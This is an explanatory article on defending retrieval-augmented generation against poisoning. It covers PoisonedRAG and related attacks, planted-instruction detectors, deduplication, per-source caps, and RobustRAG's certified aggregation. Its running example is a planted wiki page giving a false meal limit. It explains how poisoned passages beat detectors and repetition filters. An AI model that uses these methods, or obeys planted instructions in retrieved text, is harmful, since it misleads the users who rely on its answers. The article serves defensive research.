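# Defences against retrieval poisoning: limiting any one source, detecting planted instructions, and deleting content from indexes and caches

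## How a poisoned document reaches an answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages retrieved from a document collection. Companies use it for assistants that answer from internal wikis and manuals, and search engines use it to write answers from web pages. The operator, or anyone else who can add or edit documents, can change the system's answers without retraining the model. In retrieval poisoning, an attacker plants a document so that the system gives a wrong answer or follows the attacker's instructions.

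Defences against retrieval poisoning come in three kinds. The first limits how far a single source (whoever controls a set of documents, such as a publisher, web domain or account) can determine an answer. The second detects passages that contain instructions to the model. The third removes text from the system's indexes and caches after someone has deleted or corrected the original.

### From page to answer

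Suppose a company handbook limits meals on business trips to 40 euros a day. Someone with access to the company wiki adds a page that gives the limit as 400 euros. Some weeks later, an employee asks the company's assistant what the limit is.

The system prepares its documents before the question arrives. It splits each one into passages, the units it will index and retrieve. For their poisoning experiment in *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025) cut the English Wikipedia into 21,015,324 passages of 100 words each. A neural network called an encoder then turns each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar texts have embeddings close to each other. The system stores the embeddings in a vector index, a data structure that finds the ones nearest to a given embedding. The handbook passage and the planted passage go through the same steps, none of which depends on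 whether the text is true.

When the employee's question comes in, the system computes an embedding for it as well and scores the passages by similarity. A common measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product u · v multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. A value of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means that they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses three invented ones. The question is (1, 2, 2), the handbook passage is (2, 2, 1), the planted passage is (1, 2, 3) and a passage about parking is (2, −2, 1). The handbook passage scores 8/9, or 0.89, the planted passage scores 11/(3√14), or 0.98, and the parking passage scores 0. A gap like the one between the handbook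 and planted passages could easily arise in practice if the handbook mentions the limit halfway through a paragraph on travel expenses while the planted page repeats the words of the question.

The system keeps the k passages with the highest scores; Zou and colleagues used k = 5. The symbol k' stands for the number of those k passages that an attacker controls, so k' = 1 if the planted page arrives in the company of four honest passages. The language model receives the question and the k passages and writes an answer. Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, express the whole computation in one line:

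a = G(q, R_k(q, K))

Here q is the question, K the document collection, R_k(q, K) the k passages that the retriever R selects from K, G the language model, and a the answer. A poisoning attacker directly changes only K.

Many operators add caches to save time and money. A semantic cache stores earlier answers and returns one when a new question's embedding is close enough to an old one's. A prefix cache stores the model's intermediate results for text it has processed, so the model can reuse them when the same text recurs.

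### Where the planted page leaves copies

By the time the employee reads "400 euros", the claim is stored in several places. The wiki has the page and probably its revision history. The retrieval system has the text of the passage, and the vector index has its embedding. A prefix cache may hold the computation for the passage, since it was part of the model's input. The answer is in the chat log and perhaps in a semantic cache, which can return it to the next employee with a similar question without retrieving anything. If the assistant writes summaries or keeps a long-term memory, the figure can enter those too. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, points out that a false statement that enters an agent's memory once can come back in every later session that matches it.

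Now an administrator notices the page and deletes it from the wiki. That removes one copy, but the others stay until some process connects them to the deletion. Even deleting a record from the vector index may only be a soft deletion, which marks the record so that queries skip it but leaves its data in storage. *Protection Is Not One Event* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 118 papers on protecting RAG systems, describes an experiment in which soft-deleted embeddings stayed in the index until its next rebuild and an attacker could partly turn them back into text.

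An embedding left behind after its document is deleted can't affect answers if queries skip it, but it can still reveal what the text contained. A cached answer reveals less, but it can keep misinforming people after both the document and its embedding are gone.

### False claims and instructions

The planted page can carry a false claim, such as "The meal limit is 400 euros," or an order, such as a line directing any AI assistant to give 400 euros as the limit. An instruction-like passage is retrieved text that contains an order to the model.

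A single planted instruction can affect many unrelated questions. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports a test across 11 language models and 11 datasets in which one document had to make the model answer "Yes" to every question. Once the document was among the retrieved passages, the reported attack success rate was often close to 100%, and larger models resisted the attack no better than small ones. The models named in the paper have at most 32 billion parameters, so the finding about size may not hold for the largest commercial systems.

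Planted instructions also have a recognisable form, which makes them easier to detect than false claims. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small model to read a question together with its retrieved text and flag planted instructions. On Rai's own test set, the detector caught 99.4% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 2.6% of harmless texts. The 99.4% should be treated with some caution because the same generator produced both the training and the test examples. Rai then ran the detector on 300 passages from the PoisonedRAG attack, which contain false claims but no instructions, and it labelled 298 of them safe. A keyword filter flagged none. The same small model had flagged 14.3% of the false passages before training, so training it to detect instructions seems to have made it less likely to flag false claims.

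Karunanidhi found the same gap in their own product, Aegis, a memory system for AI agents. Its four-stage screening had caught 83.2% of indirect planted instructions in a benchmark. Karunanidhi then wrote 360 plain false statements into the memory, three for each of 120 test questions, and the screening refused none. The false statements made up 1.2% of the stored entries and cut the share of correct answers from 85% to 30%.

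One of these false statements gave a user's number of Spotify playlists as 15, when it was actually 20. Karunanidhi argues that no feature of such a sentence separates it from a true one, so a filter would have to know the answer already to reject it. "The meal limit is 400 euros" is as fluent and polite as "The meal limit is 40 euros," so fluency tests fail. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) reports that screening by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model, did worse than chance at separating poisoned passages from clean ones, because a language model had written the poisoned ones.

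The argument covers detectors that examine a passage on its own. It does not rule out comparing the passage with other text, such as the handbook in the same collection.

### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues presented PoisonedRAG at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025 and call it the first knowledge corruption attack on RAG. The attacker chooses a target question and a wrong answer to it. The formula above implies two conditions for the planted text. It must be similar enough to the question to enter the top k (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues test the generation condition by giving the model only the planted text, reasoning that a text that works alone is more likely to work alongside others.

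The conditions can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question will rank very high but contain no answer. PoisonedRAG therefore joins two pieces of text, one for each condition. A language model writes the piece containing the false claim. In the "black-box" version, where the attacker has no access to the retriever, the other piece is the question itself. In the "white-box" version, it is wording optimised against the retriever's known parameters.

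*PoisonedRAG* (2024) tests each piece separately. On Natural Questions, a standard set of search-engine questions, the retrieval piece alone filled the top five places but produced the attacker's answer only 3% of the time. The false claim alone succeeded for 69% of the questions, although it filled only about half of the places. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, the false claim alone worked every time. Whoever wrote the 400-euro page may therefore have needed only to state the false claim.

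Research on these attacks mainly measures the attack success rate, the share of targeted queries for which the system gives the output the attacker chose. Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three sets, planted five texts per question and retrieved five passages for each. With Google's PaLM 2 as the language model, the black-box attack succeeded for 97% of the questions from Natural Questions (a collection of 2.7 million texts), 99% from HotpotQA (5.2 million) and 91% from MS MARCO, a set of Bing queries (8.8 million). When they ran the same questions against the 21 million Wikipedia passages, the rates were 95%, 100% and 94%.

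A larger collection therefore gave no protection here, probably because a planted text competes only with passages on the same subject, and there may be only a handful of those among the millions. Size does seem to matter when the attacker plants fewer documents. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) planted one document per question and found that retrieval and attack success both declined overall as the collection grew.

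Five planted texts and k = 5 is a generous arrangement for the attacker, because it can leave no honest passage for the model to read. The technical report also gives the success rate for each number of planted texts among the five retrieved, which is more informative for anyone designing a defence:

| Question set | k' = 1 | k' = 2 | k' = 3 | k' = 4 | k' = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
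| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
| MS MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

When one of the five retrieved passages is planted, the model still gives the attacker's chosen answer about half the time. This is source dominance, in which one source determines the answer even though the other retrieved sources disagree with it or don't address the question. If the model followed the majority, the attacker's success rates in the first column would be much lower, at least where the other four passages contained the correct answer.

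Zou and colleagues also tested some simple defences. Rewording the question before retrieval lowered the attack's success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%. Removing duplicate texts had no effect because the planted texts all differ. Retrieving 50 passages instead of five reduced the planted texts to about a tenth of the total, but the attack still succeeded for 41% of the HotpotQA questions. An operator would not easily notice the attack from answers to other questions, because among 1,000 questions that the attacker had not targeted, the black-box texts appeared in the retrieved passages for only 0.3% and changed no answers.

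These figures are limited to questions with short factual answers and to old models (PaLM 2, GPT-4, LLaMA-2 and others of that generation). An attack counts as successful if the attacker's answer appears anywhere in the output. One GPT-4 reply counted even though it placed the false claim "in an alternate universe" and then gave the true answer. When Zou and colleagues checked the GPT-4 outputs by hand, the success rate fell from 97% to 92%. The same kind of matching would also accept "400 euros" when the expected answer was "40". Other test conditions can give far lower rates. One table in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) lists success rates of 3% and 5%, with no defence in place, for what appear to be the two versions of PoisonedRAG.

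Most of this research still starts from PoisonedRAG. *GuardRAG* (2026), a recent defence, uses the same k = 5, the same three question sets and the same matching rule for counting successes. Single-document attacks such as DenialRAG use PoisonedRAG as a baseline.

### What the attacker and the defender can do

The attacker in this literature is fairly weak. Zhurekbay and colleagues assume an attacker who can edit a public paragraph, get a web page indexed or change an entry in an internal knowledge base, but who cannot see the retriever, the model, its system prompt or the other documents. The attacker only needs to know which question people will ask. The handbook attacker fits this description, and so does a disgruntled employee with a wiki account.

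The defender runs the retriever and the model, and can reword the question, drop or rewrite passages, change the prompt or check the answer before anyone sees it. The defender does not control everyone who writes to the collection, or know which retrieved passage, if any, is hostile.

Limits on a single source apply between retrieval and generation, when the system chooses passages or combines them into an answer. They can work against both payloads because nobody has to recognise the bad passage. However, the k retrieved passages must include honest ones, and the limits must count sources instead of passages, since an attacker could otherwise get around them by writing five pages.

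The form of the limit also matters. Aegis ranks entries by a weighted sum of similarity and trust in the channel that delivered them. Trust is 0 for untrusted channels and 0.7 for internal ones, so an untrusted entry outranks an internal one, other things being equal, when its advantage in similarity exceeds 0.7 × w_t / w_s, where w_t and w_s are the weights on trust and similarity. The default weights put that threshold at 0.175. The false statements in Karunanidhi's test had an advantage of 0.32, and the defence made no measurable difference. Raising the threshold to 0.544 increased accuracy under attack from 30% to 47.5%. But in a separate test with no attack, where the true evidence had arrived through an untrusted channel, the same setting cut accuracy from 86% to 4%. Karunanidhi concludes that a system should cap the share of retrieved text that untrusted sources can fill, but has not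 yet built one that does.

Detectors of planted instructions can check a passage before it enters the index, or after retrieval and before the model receives it. The later check can use the question as well as the passage. Neither check will stop the 400-euro page if it contains only the wrong number and no instructions.

Deletion removes the poisoned page from the index and the caches, along with anything else the system derived from it. It starts only after somebody has found the page, so it cannot help the first employee who asked about the meal limit, but it may entirely determine whether the second is told 40 or 400.

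## One source repeated across several databases

A company may keep its documents in several databases, such as a wiki, an archive and a help-desk collection, and let its assistant search them all. Routine copying can carry a planted page from one database into the others, so the assistant retrieves it more than once. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, measured how much this helps an attacker.

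They attacked RAG systems in 432 configurations, using 100 pairs of similar questions from HotpotQA and MS MARCO. They compared three retrievers: BM25, which ranks passages by the words they share with the question; BGE, which uses embeddings; and a graph-based retriever, which follows connections between related documents. They also varied the number of retrieved passages (k = 2, 3 or 5), how they split documents into passages, and the language model. For each question, a model wrote a passage promoting a wrong answer. They put this passage in the system's only database, in one of two databases, or in both. The second database was a copy of the first, so adding a clean one doubled the number of unpoisoned passages without adding new information.

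A linear regression then estimated the average effect of each choice with the others held constant. The effects below are in percentage points.

| Change | Attack success rate | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 | −8.8 |
| Graph-based retriever instead of BM25 | −14.3 | +6.5 |
| BGE instead of BM25 | −7.3 | +9.8 |
| Poisoning the second database too | +6.2 | −6.6 |
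| Adding a second, clean database | −4.4 | +6.0 |

The effects in the last two rows nearly cancel out, so a company with two poisoned databases has an attack success rate only about 1.8 points higher than a company with one, presumably because the ratio of planted to honest passages is the same. In the rankings, the clean database likewise pushed the best-placed planted passage down by 1.7 places on average, and poisoning that database brought it back up by 1.6.

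These averages may not carry over to other systems. The retriever's effect depended heavily on the question set, and the published tables give no standard errors. Passage length made little difference, but Pereira and colleagues compared only two lengths (512 and 768 tokens) and used no reranker, a second model that re-sorts the retrieved passages. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) reports that attack success is highly sensitive to both passage length and reranking.

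*Micro-Collaborative Poisoning* (Pereira, Maia and Praça, 2026), a follow-up with 108 configurations, spread each false claim over five passages that look plausible on their own. Poisoning the second database now added 11.0 points to the attack success rate, while a clean second database removed 8.4. The graph-based retriever's advantage over BM25 shrank from 14.3 points to 6.4. Raising k from 2 to 5 added 7.6 points, because the retriever could then return more of the five passages together.

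### Why repetition works

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting tables about invented people, places and products. One table came from a government agency and the other from a social media user, and most models favoured the agency. When the user's table appeared twice under the same username, all 13 models switched to the user's version. The repetition shifted their preference by 30 points on average. Attributing the second copy to a different user increased the shift only slightly, to 34 points. When the table appeared once with both usernames above it, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the agency.

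The models therefore responded mostly to repeated text, and much less to the number of people behind it. An operator could respond by showing each text once, with a list of its sources. Telling the models to ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore their original preferences. The models had to choose between two answers, so the effect may differ in ordinary use.

More copies of a report do not always make it more persuasive. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, asked models to judge false claims about invented people. Microsoft's phi4 accepted 21% of the claims after reading one news report, 90% after three identical reports from different outlets, and 50% after ten.

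### Removing near-duplicates

The most direct remedy is to delete the copies. *POISONCRAFT* (2025) describes exact-match filtering as common practice when operators load documents into a retrieval system. It would merge the replicas of the planted wiki page, but it misses a copy with a single changed word. Near-duplicate filters therefore measure overlap, often with the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of words A and B:

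J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

This is the number of words that the texts share, divided by the number of different words in both. Lee and Kim (2026), in *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG*, tested a filter with a threshold of 0.60 on groups of six planted passages. It flagged every group of identical copies and none of the groups that a language model had reworded. A filter based on embeddings did better on the reworded groups, but it also flagged honest passages about the same topic:

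| Cosine similarity threshold | Reworded groups flagged | Honest same-topic pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| 0.95 | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| 0.99 | 2.0% | 0.2% |

Lee and Kim also had the model Qwen2.5-72B answer 500 questions, each from ten passages: six planted, two supporting the correct answer and two others. It gave the attacker's answer 4.0% of the time when the planted passages were identical and 22.8% when they were reworded. A word-overlap filter therefore catches the copies that are less useful to the attacker. Removing identical copies is still worthwhile, because the model answered only 16.4% of the questions correctly when all six were present. Most of its other replies were refusals or wrong answers that the attacker had not chosen.

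The filter also removes honest repetition. If the handbook, the onboarding guide and the FAQ all give the meal limit in the same words, the filter keeps only one of them, and a three-to-one majority against the planted page becomes a tie. A filter would presumably also have removed the benefit of the clean replica in the database experiment.

A filter can even treat a contradiction as a copy. "The meal limit is 40 euros" and "The meal limit is 400 euros" contain seven different words between them and share five, which gives a Jaccard similarity of 0.71. A filter with a threshold of 0.60 would keep only one. Full passages usually contain enough differing text to avoid this, unless the planted page is an altered copy of the handbook page. In that case, keeping the older version would preserve the handbook page, but the same rule would discard the company's own correction when the limit changes.

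### Maximal marginal relevance

Maximal marginal relevance (MMR) penalises similar passages without deleting them. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed it to reduce redundancy in search results and summaries, long before anyone worried about poisoned RAG systems. It fills the places one at a time, each with the passage that has the highest value of:

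MMR = max over Dᵢ in R \ S of [ λ · Sim₁(Dᵢ, Q) − (1 − λ) · max over Dⱼ in S of Sim₂(Dᵢ, Dⱼ) ]

Q is the query, R is the ranked list of retrieved passages, S is the set of passages already chosen, and R \ S is the set not yet chosen. Sim₁ measures similarity to the query, and Sim₂ measures similarity between passages. MMR gives the ordinary ranking by relevance when λ = 1 and selects only for diversity when λ = 0.

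The invented embeddings from the meal-limit example show how sensitive the result can be to λ. Suppose that the index holds two identical copies of the planted page, (1, 2, 3), along with the handbook passage, (2, 2, 1), and the parking passage, (2, −2, 1). One copy of the planted page takes first place because it is closest to the question. The candidates for second place score as follows, with cosine similarity for both measures:

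| λ | Second planted copy | Handbook | Parking | Second place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.406 | −0.295 | −0.062 | Parking |
| 0.5 | −0.010 | 0.044 | −0.045 | Handbook |
| 0.7 | 0.386 | 0.382 | −0.027 | Planted copy |

The handbook comes second only if λ is between about 0.45 and 0.69. Above that range, the penalty is too weak to keep the copy out of second place. Below it, a passage about parking ranks above the handbook, because the handbook is penalised for resembling the planted page, which also discusses the meal limit. MMR cannot distinguish a passage that repeats the planted claim from one that corrects it. It also penalises a second honest page about the limit, and the planted page stays first at all of these settings.

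### Capping passages per source

A cap limits the number of passages from each source, so an attacker can't get around it by rewording them. With a cap of c passages per source, an attacker who controls s sources can fill at most s × c of the k places. Honest passages keep a majority if s × c < k/2 and honest sources can fill the remaining places. With k = 10 and c = 1, four hostile sources leave room for six honest passages, but five leave room for only five, which is not a majority. With c = 2, three hostile sources can take six places.

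The system has to apply the cap after it merges the results from all its databases. If each of d databases applies its own cap of c results per source, s hostile sources can take up to d × s × c places. Three hostile sources present in two databases could then take six of ten places, even with c = 1.

Even if most of the retrieved passages are honest, most of the honest ones may be irrelevant. If only the handbook gives the meal limit, the ten passages might include four planted ones, the handbook and five about parking and hotels. Even a relevant majority may not be enough. In the PoisonedRAG experiments, one planted passage among five produced the attacker's answer about half the time. A cap is therefore more useful with a method that favours the majority's answer, such as RobustRAG's voting over passages. There seem to be no published measurements of how well per-source caps work against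 poisoning, so the case for them rests mainly on this arithmetic.

An attacker can increase s, which the arithmetic treats as fixed. A web domain costs a few euros a year, and a forum account is usually free. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) found that ChatGPT cited 14.7 sources per answer on average, Copilot 8.4, Perplexity 7.9 and Gemini 7.3. If those systems retrieved about as many passages as they cite and allowed one per domain, an attacker would need eight domains for a majority of 15 passages, and four for a majority of seven.

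The operator must also decide what counts as one source, and a bad choice can make the cap harmful. The handbook and the planted page are both on the company's intranet. If the system counts the intranet as one source and allows it one passage, the planted page takes that place because its similarity is 0.98, and the cap excludes the only authoritative document. Counting by author would avoid this, but an attacker could open more accounts. A cap of one would also still admit only one handbook passage, even when the limit is in one passage and the exceptions are in another.

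### Copies that look independent

Honest publishers also repeat each other. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English news articles from 6,877 outlets and found that 18.9% closely matched an article from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because their sample contained only about 28% of the full collection and so missed many matching articles. They then classified 150 of the matching pairs with an AI assistant's help:

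| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Outlets with the same owner | 40 |
| Other syndicated content | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| Republished by an aggregator | 1 |
| False match, such as shared login text | 27 |

A cap that groups outlets by owner would catch the 40 same-owner pairs but miss most of the other 83 genuine ones. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) defines independence more strictly. Its grading instructions group sources by where their evidence originated, so two newspapers count as two sources if each interviewed a witness, but as one if both reprinted the same interview.

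Metales and colleagues tested a similar idea in a simulated news stream. They grouped matching articles into chains and showed a language model only the earliest report from each chain before it judged a claim. Across four models, this lowered the acceptance rate for copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points and the rate for true claims by at most 4.2 points.

Requiring two chains, with no model to judge the claim, worked badly. The rule rejected the half of the true claims that had only one source and accepted 57% of the copied lies. The detector recognised each copy with a probability of 0.92, so the chance of missing at least one of ten copies was 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 0.57, and a missed copy counts as a second source. Missed copies would also give an attacker extra places under a cap on any one source.

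Their text-matching detector also missed all 200 articles that phi4 had reworded. A different test, which checks how many of an article's names, numbers and quotations are new, caught 91% of them and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. But it recognised only 17% of the pairs in which journalists had reworked the same source, probably because journalists usually add their own details. Neither test can detect hostile sources that agree on a lie and write about it separately.

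### Allow-lists and reserved places

An operator who accepts only approved sources doesn't have to judge whether sources are independent. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested the reverse, blocking sites that anyone can edit, such as Reddit and Wikipedia. These sites supplied 17% to 23% of the pages that three open research agents retrieved. In simulated searches, adding as few as 13 words to the search snippet of one such page put a name chosen by the attacker, such as a product, into 38% to 51% of the reports whose agents received the snippet. A cap on results from any one source would do little against this attack, because the attacker needs only one search result. Blocking the sites stopped the attack but made the reports worse.

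Reserving places for a trusted collection is less drastic. If r of the k places are reserved, an attacker who cannot write to that collection can hold at most k − r places (four when k = 10 and r = 6), however many domains or accounts they create. The trusted collection must contain enough relevant passages to fill its share, and too large a quota would crowd out good evidence from elsewhere.

The database experiments come closest to testing this arrangement, although they reserved no places. The clean database lowered the attack success rate by 4.4 points in the original experiment and 8.4 in the follow-up. In both, poisoning that database more than cancelled the benefit. In the meal-limit example, a reserved quota would help if it covered only the handbook and only a few people could edit the handbook. A quota for the whole company wiki would make the 400-euro page eligible for a reserved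 place.

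## RobustRAG: answering from each passage separately

A cap on passages per source can keep an attacker's passages in the minority. However, a single planted passage can still decide the answer if the model reads all the passages together, because nothing limits the weight it gives to any one of them. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed RobustRAG, a defence that limits this weight. The model answers the question from each passage separately, and the system then combines the answers, a strategy they call isolate-then-aggregate. For some questions, they can prove the combined answer will be correct whatever the planted passage contains.

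### Separate answers

RobustRAG divides the k retrieved passages into groups of ω consecutively ranked passages, which gives m = ⌈k/ω⌉ groups (k/ω rounded up). The model answers the question using one group at a time and can reply "I don't know" if the group doesn't contain the answer. Each passage belongs to only one group, so k' planted passages can corrupt at most k' of the m answers. Most of the experiments used k = 10 and ω = 1, which gives ten answers from one passage each.

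For multiple-choice questions, the system can take a vote. Free-text answers are harder to count, because "40 euros" and "The limit is EUR 40 a day" are the same answer in different words. Xiang and colleagues developed two ways of combining them. One counts keywords in the finished answers, and the other adds up probabilities while the model is writing.

### Counting keywords

The system first sets aside the replies of "I don't know" and counts the remaining n answers. It then extracts the informative words from each answer, mainly nouns, names, numbers and adjectives, along with phrases made up of them. Each word counts only once per answer, so a passage can't gain influence by repeating "400" fifty times. The system keeps the words whose count is at least

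μ = min(αn, β)

where α is a share of the answers and β is an upper limit on the threshold. Finally, the model receives the question again with the surviving words in alphabetical order, but without any of the passages, and writes the answer.

For short answers, the default settings are α = 0.2 and β = 3. The table applies them to the meal-limit question with ten retrieved passages, ignoring all words except the two amounts.

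| Planted answers ("400") | Honest answers ("40") | "I don't know" | n | μ | Amounts kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 40 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 9 | 1.8 | 40 and 400 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 6 | 1.2 | 40 |
| 1 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 40 and 400 |

With eight genuine answers, the single "400" falls below the threshold and RobustRAG removes it. If a second planted passage replaces a genuine one, n is still 9 and μ is still 1.8, but "400" now has a count of 2, so RobustRAG keeps it. The word list doesn't include the counts, so the final prompt contains both amounts but doesn't show that seven answers gave 40 and two gave 400.

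A word that appears only in planted passages is guaranteed to be removed only if the threshold is higher than the number of planted passages, k'. Both αn and β must therefore exceed k'. With the default settings and ten passages, αn is at most 2, so β = 3 never takes effect, and two planted passages that agree can always get their word onto the list. Even one planted passage can do so if fewer than five honest passages answer the question.

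Raising α to 0.3 would remove "400" from every row of the table, but it would also remove a correct detail that only two of nine answers mention, such as a higher limit for trips abroad. In Xiang and colleagues' tests, higher thresholds made the system more robust but slightly less accurate when there was no attack.

### Adding up next-token probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a probability for every possible next token. RobustRAG's second method combines these probabilities before the model has chosen a token. It leaves out passages for which "I don't know" is almost certain to be the reply (a probability of at least 0.99). For each remaining passage j, the model computes a list of probabilities v_j from the question, that passage and the answer so far. The system adds up the lists:

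v̂ = Σ v_j

It then compares the two highest token totals, p₁ and p₂. If p₁ − p₂ is greater than a threshold η, it writes the token with the highest total. Otherwise, it writes the token that the model predicts from the question and the answer so far, without any retrieved passage. The process repeats until the answer is complete.

Suppose the answer so far is "The limit is", and treat each amount as one token. With each of eight honest passages, the model gives "40" a probability of 0.9, and with the planted passage it gives "400" a probability of 1. The totals are 7.2 for "40" and 1 for "400". With seven honest passages and two planted ones, the totals are 6.3 and 2, so "40" still has the higher total, although keyword counting would have let "400" through. No passage can add more than 1 to a token's total, however forceful its wording.

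Xiang and colleagues used η = 0 for short answers, so the fallback applied only to ties. For biographies of several sentences, they used η = 1 or η = 4. With η = 4, three planted passages and six genuine ones, the lead of "40" would be 5.4 − 3 = 2.4, which is below η, so the system would fall back. The attacker couldn't choose the amount, but the employee would get a guess, because the model would predict the amount without the passages, its only source for the company's rules. The fallback works better for words that follow from the grammar of the sentence.

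This method needs the model's probabilities at every step. Xiang and colleagues didn't run it on GPT-3.5 because each token would have needed separate calls to OpenAI's servers. Keyword counting works with any model that returns text.

### How the certificate works

Certified accuracy is the share of queries proven to be answered correctly no matter what k' attacker-controlled passages contain. The proof assumes an attacker who knows the whole system and can insert k' passages with any content at any rank. These push the k' lowest-ranked benign passages out of the top k, leaving k − k' benign passages. Xiang and colleagues work out every answer that RobustRAG could give from those remaining passages plus k' unknown ones. The query is certified if all of these answers are correct.

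Voting is the simplest case. Suppose nine honest passages give five votes to the right option and three to the runner-up. One planted passage can raise the runner-up to at most four votes, so the right option still wins.

Keyword counting requires more work, because the attacker may influence which words reach the final prompt. Suppose that eight of nine honest passages answer "40", the ninth leads to "I don't know", and one of the eight answers also mentions breakfast. If the planted passage produces an answer, n = 9 and μ = 1.8. Each word then falls into one of three categories:

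| Count in the honest answers | Effect of one planted passage | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.8 | The word always stays | "40" (8) |
| From 0.8 up to 1.8 | The attacker can add the missing vote or withhold it | "breakfast" (1) |
| Below 0.8 | The word never stays | "400" (0) |

Only two word lists are possible, "40" alone and "40" with "breakfast". (If the planted passage leads to "I don't know", μ is 1.6 and only "40" survives, which is the first list.) Running the model on both lists shows whether the answer is always correct. If the attacker can control whether each of j words is included, there are 2ʲ lists. When j exceeds 15, Xiang and colleagues skip this check and count the question as uncertified.

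The proof covers attacks that nobody has invented yet because it depends only on the number of planted passages, not their text. A planted passage can corrupt only one of the ten answers, whether it contains a false claim, an instruction to the model or a string of nonsense.

The certification for keyword counting depends on μ being greater than the number of planted answers. If only four honest passages answer the question, one planted answer makes n = 5 and μ = 1. Any word the attacker chooses then survives, so nobody can list all the possible outcomes. The published pseudocode tries only words found in the honest answers and doesn't check for this case. If the experiments didn't check for it either, the certified figures for keyword counting may be too high.

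For the probability method, the proof is based on the top token's lead when only the honest passages are counted. The attacker can reduce this lead by at most k'. With η = 0, a token is safe if its lead is greater than k', and the answer is certified if it is correct and every token is safe. If η is at least k', the attacker can only switch some tokens between the honest choice and the fallback. The calculation follows both branches each time, which sometimes produced more than 1,000 possible biographies. In some of those cases, Xiang and colleagues scored a random sample of 100, so those figures are estimates.

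An operator can't run this check on a live question, because it requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be clean. Certified accuracy measures how often the guarantee held on a test set, but users can't tell from the system whether it holds for a particular answer.

### Results with one planted passage

Xiang and colleagues tested RobustRAG on 100 questions from each set, with ten passages from Google Search per question. With k' = 1, certified accuracy on multiple-choice questions about current events was 71% for Mistral-7B and 69% for Llama-2-7B. Certified accuracy was much lower for short free-text answers, probably because answers from unpoisoned passages can be worded differently and so don't always support the same keyword or token. The ranges in the table cover the two ways of combining answers.

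| Model | Question set | No retrieval | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | RealtimeQA (current events) | 8% | 62–71% | 37–38% |
| Mistral-7B | Natural Questions | 30% | 61–62% | 26–29% |
| Llama-2-7B | RealtimeQA | 2% | 61–64% | 31–34% |
| Llama-2-7B | Natural Questions | 10% | 53–56% | 31–36% |

A model that ignores all retrieved passages is immune to poisoned ones, so the no-retrieval column is a useful comparison. Mistral-7B answered 30% of the Natural Questions without retrieval, slightly more than RobustRAG could guarantee. The certificate is more useful on RealtimeQA, where the model can answer few questions without retrieval. With only 100 questions per set, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

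The attacks tested did far less damage than the certificate allows. Xiang and colleagues planted either an instruction or a false claim, repeated ten times within one passage. Without a defence, the instruction succeeded for 66% to 97% of the short-answer questions and the false claim for 37% to 80%. With RobustRAG, no attack success rate exceeded 15%. Using keyword counting, Mistral-7B still answered 72% of the RealtimeQA questions correctly under either attack, although its certified accuracy was only 38%. A stronger attack might bring accuracy closer to 38%, but if the proof holds, no attack limited to one planted passage can push it lower. Zhurekbay and colleagues later tested RobustRAG against DenialRAG, which also needs only one document.

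The guarantee weakens as k' grows. On the multiple-choice questions, certified accuracy was above 50% with three planted passages out of ten but fell to zero with five. The guarantee also weakens if the attacker can edit an existing page, as someone with access to the company handbook could, because an edit can remove a highly ranked honest passage, whereas an insertion only pushes out the lowest-ranked one. For Mistral-7B, allowing one edit instead of one insertion reduced certified accuracy from 71% to 59% on multiple choice and from 29% to 13% on Natural Questions with the probability method.

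RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary RAG. Each of its ten separate calls processed only one passage, so the total time didn't increase tenfold.

### Later tests on newer models

In *RAGSentinel*, Quan, Gao and colleagues retested RobustRAG in August 2026 as a baseline for their own defence. They used Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which are newer than most of the original models but no larger. With one planted passage, RobustRAG still kept the attack success rate between 3% and 18% on Natural Questions and MS MARCO, but the rate was between 19% and 40% on HotpotQA.

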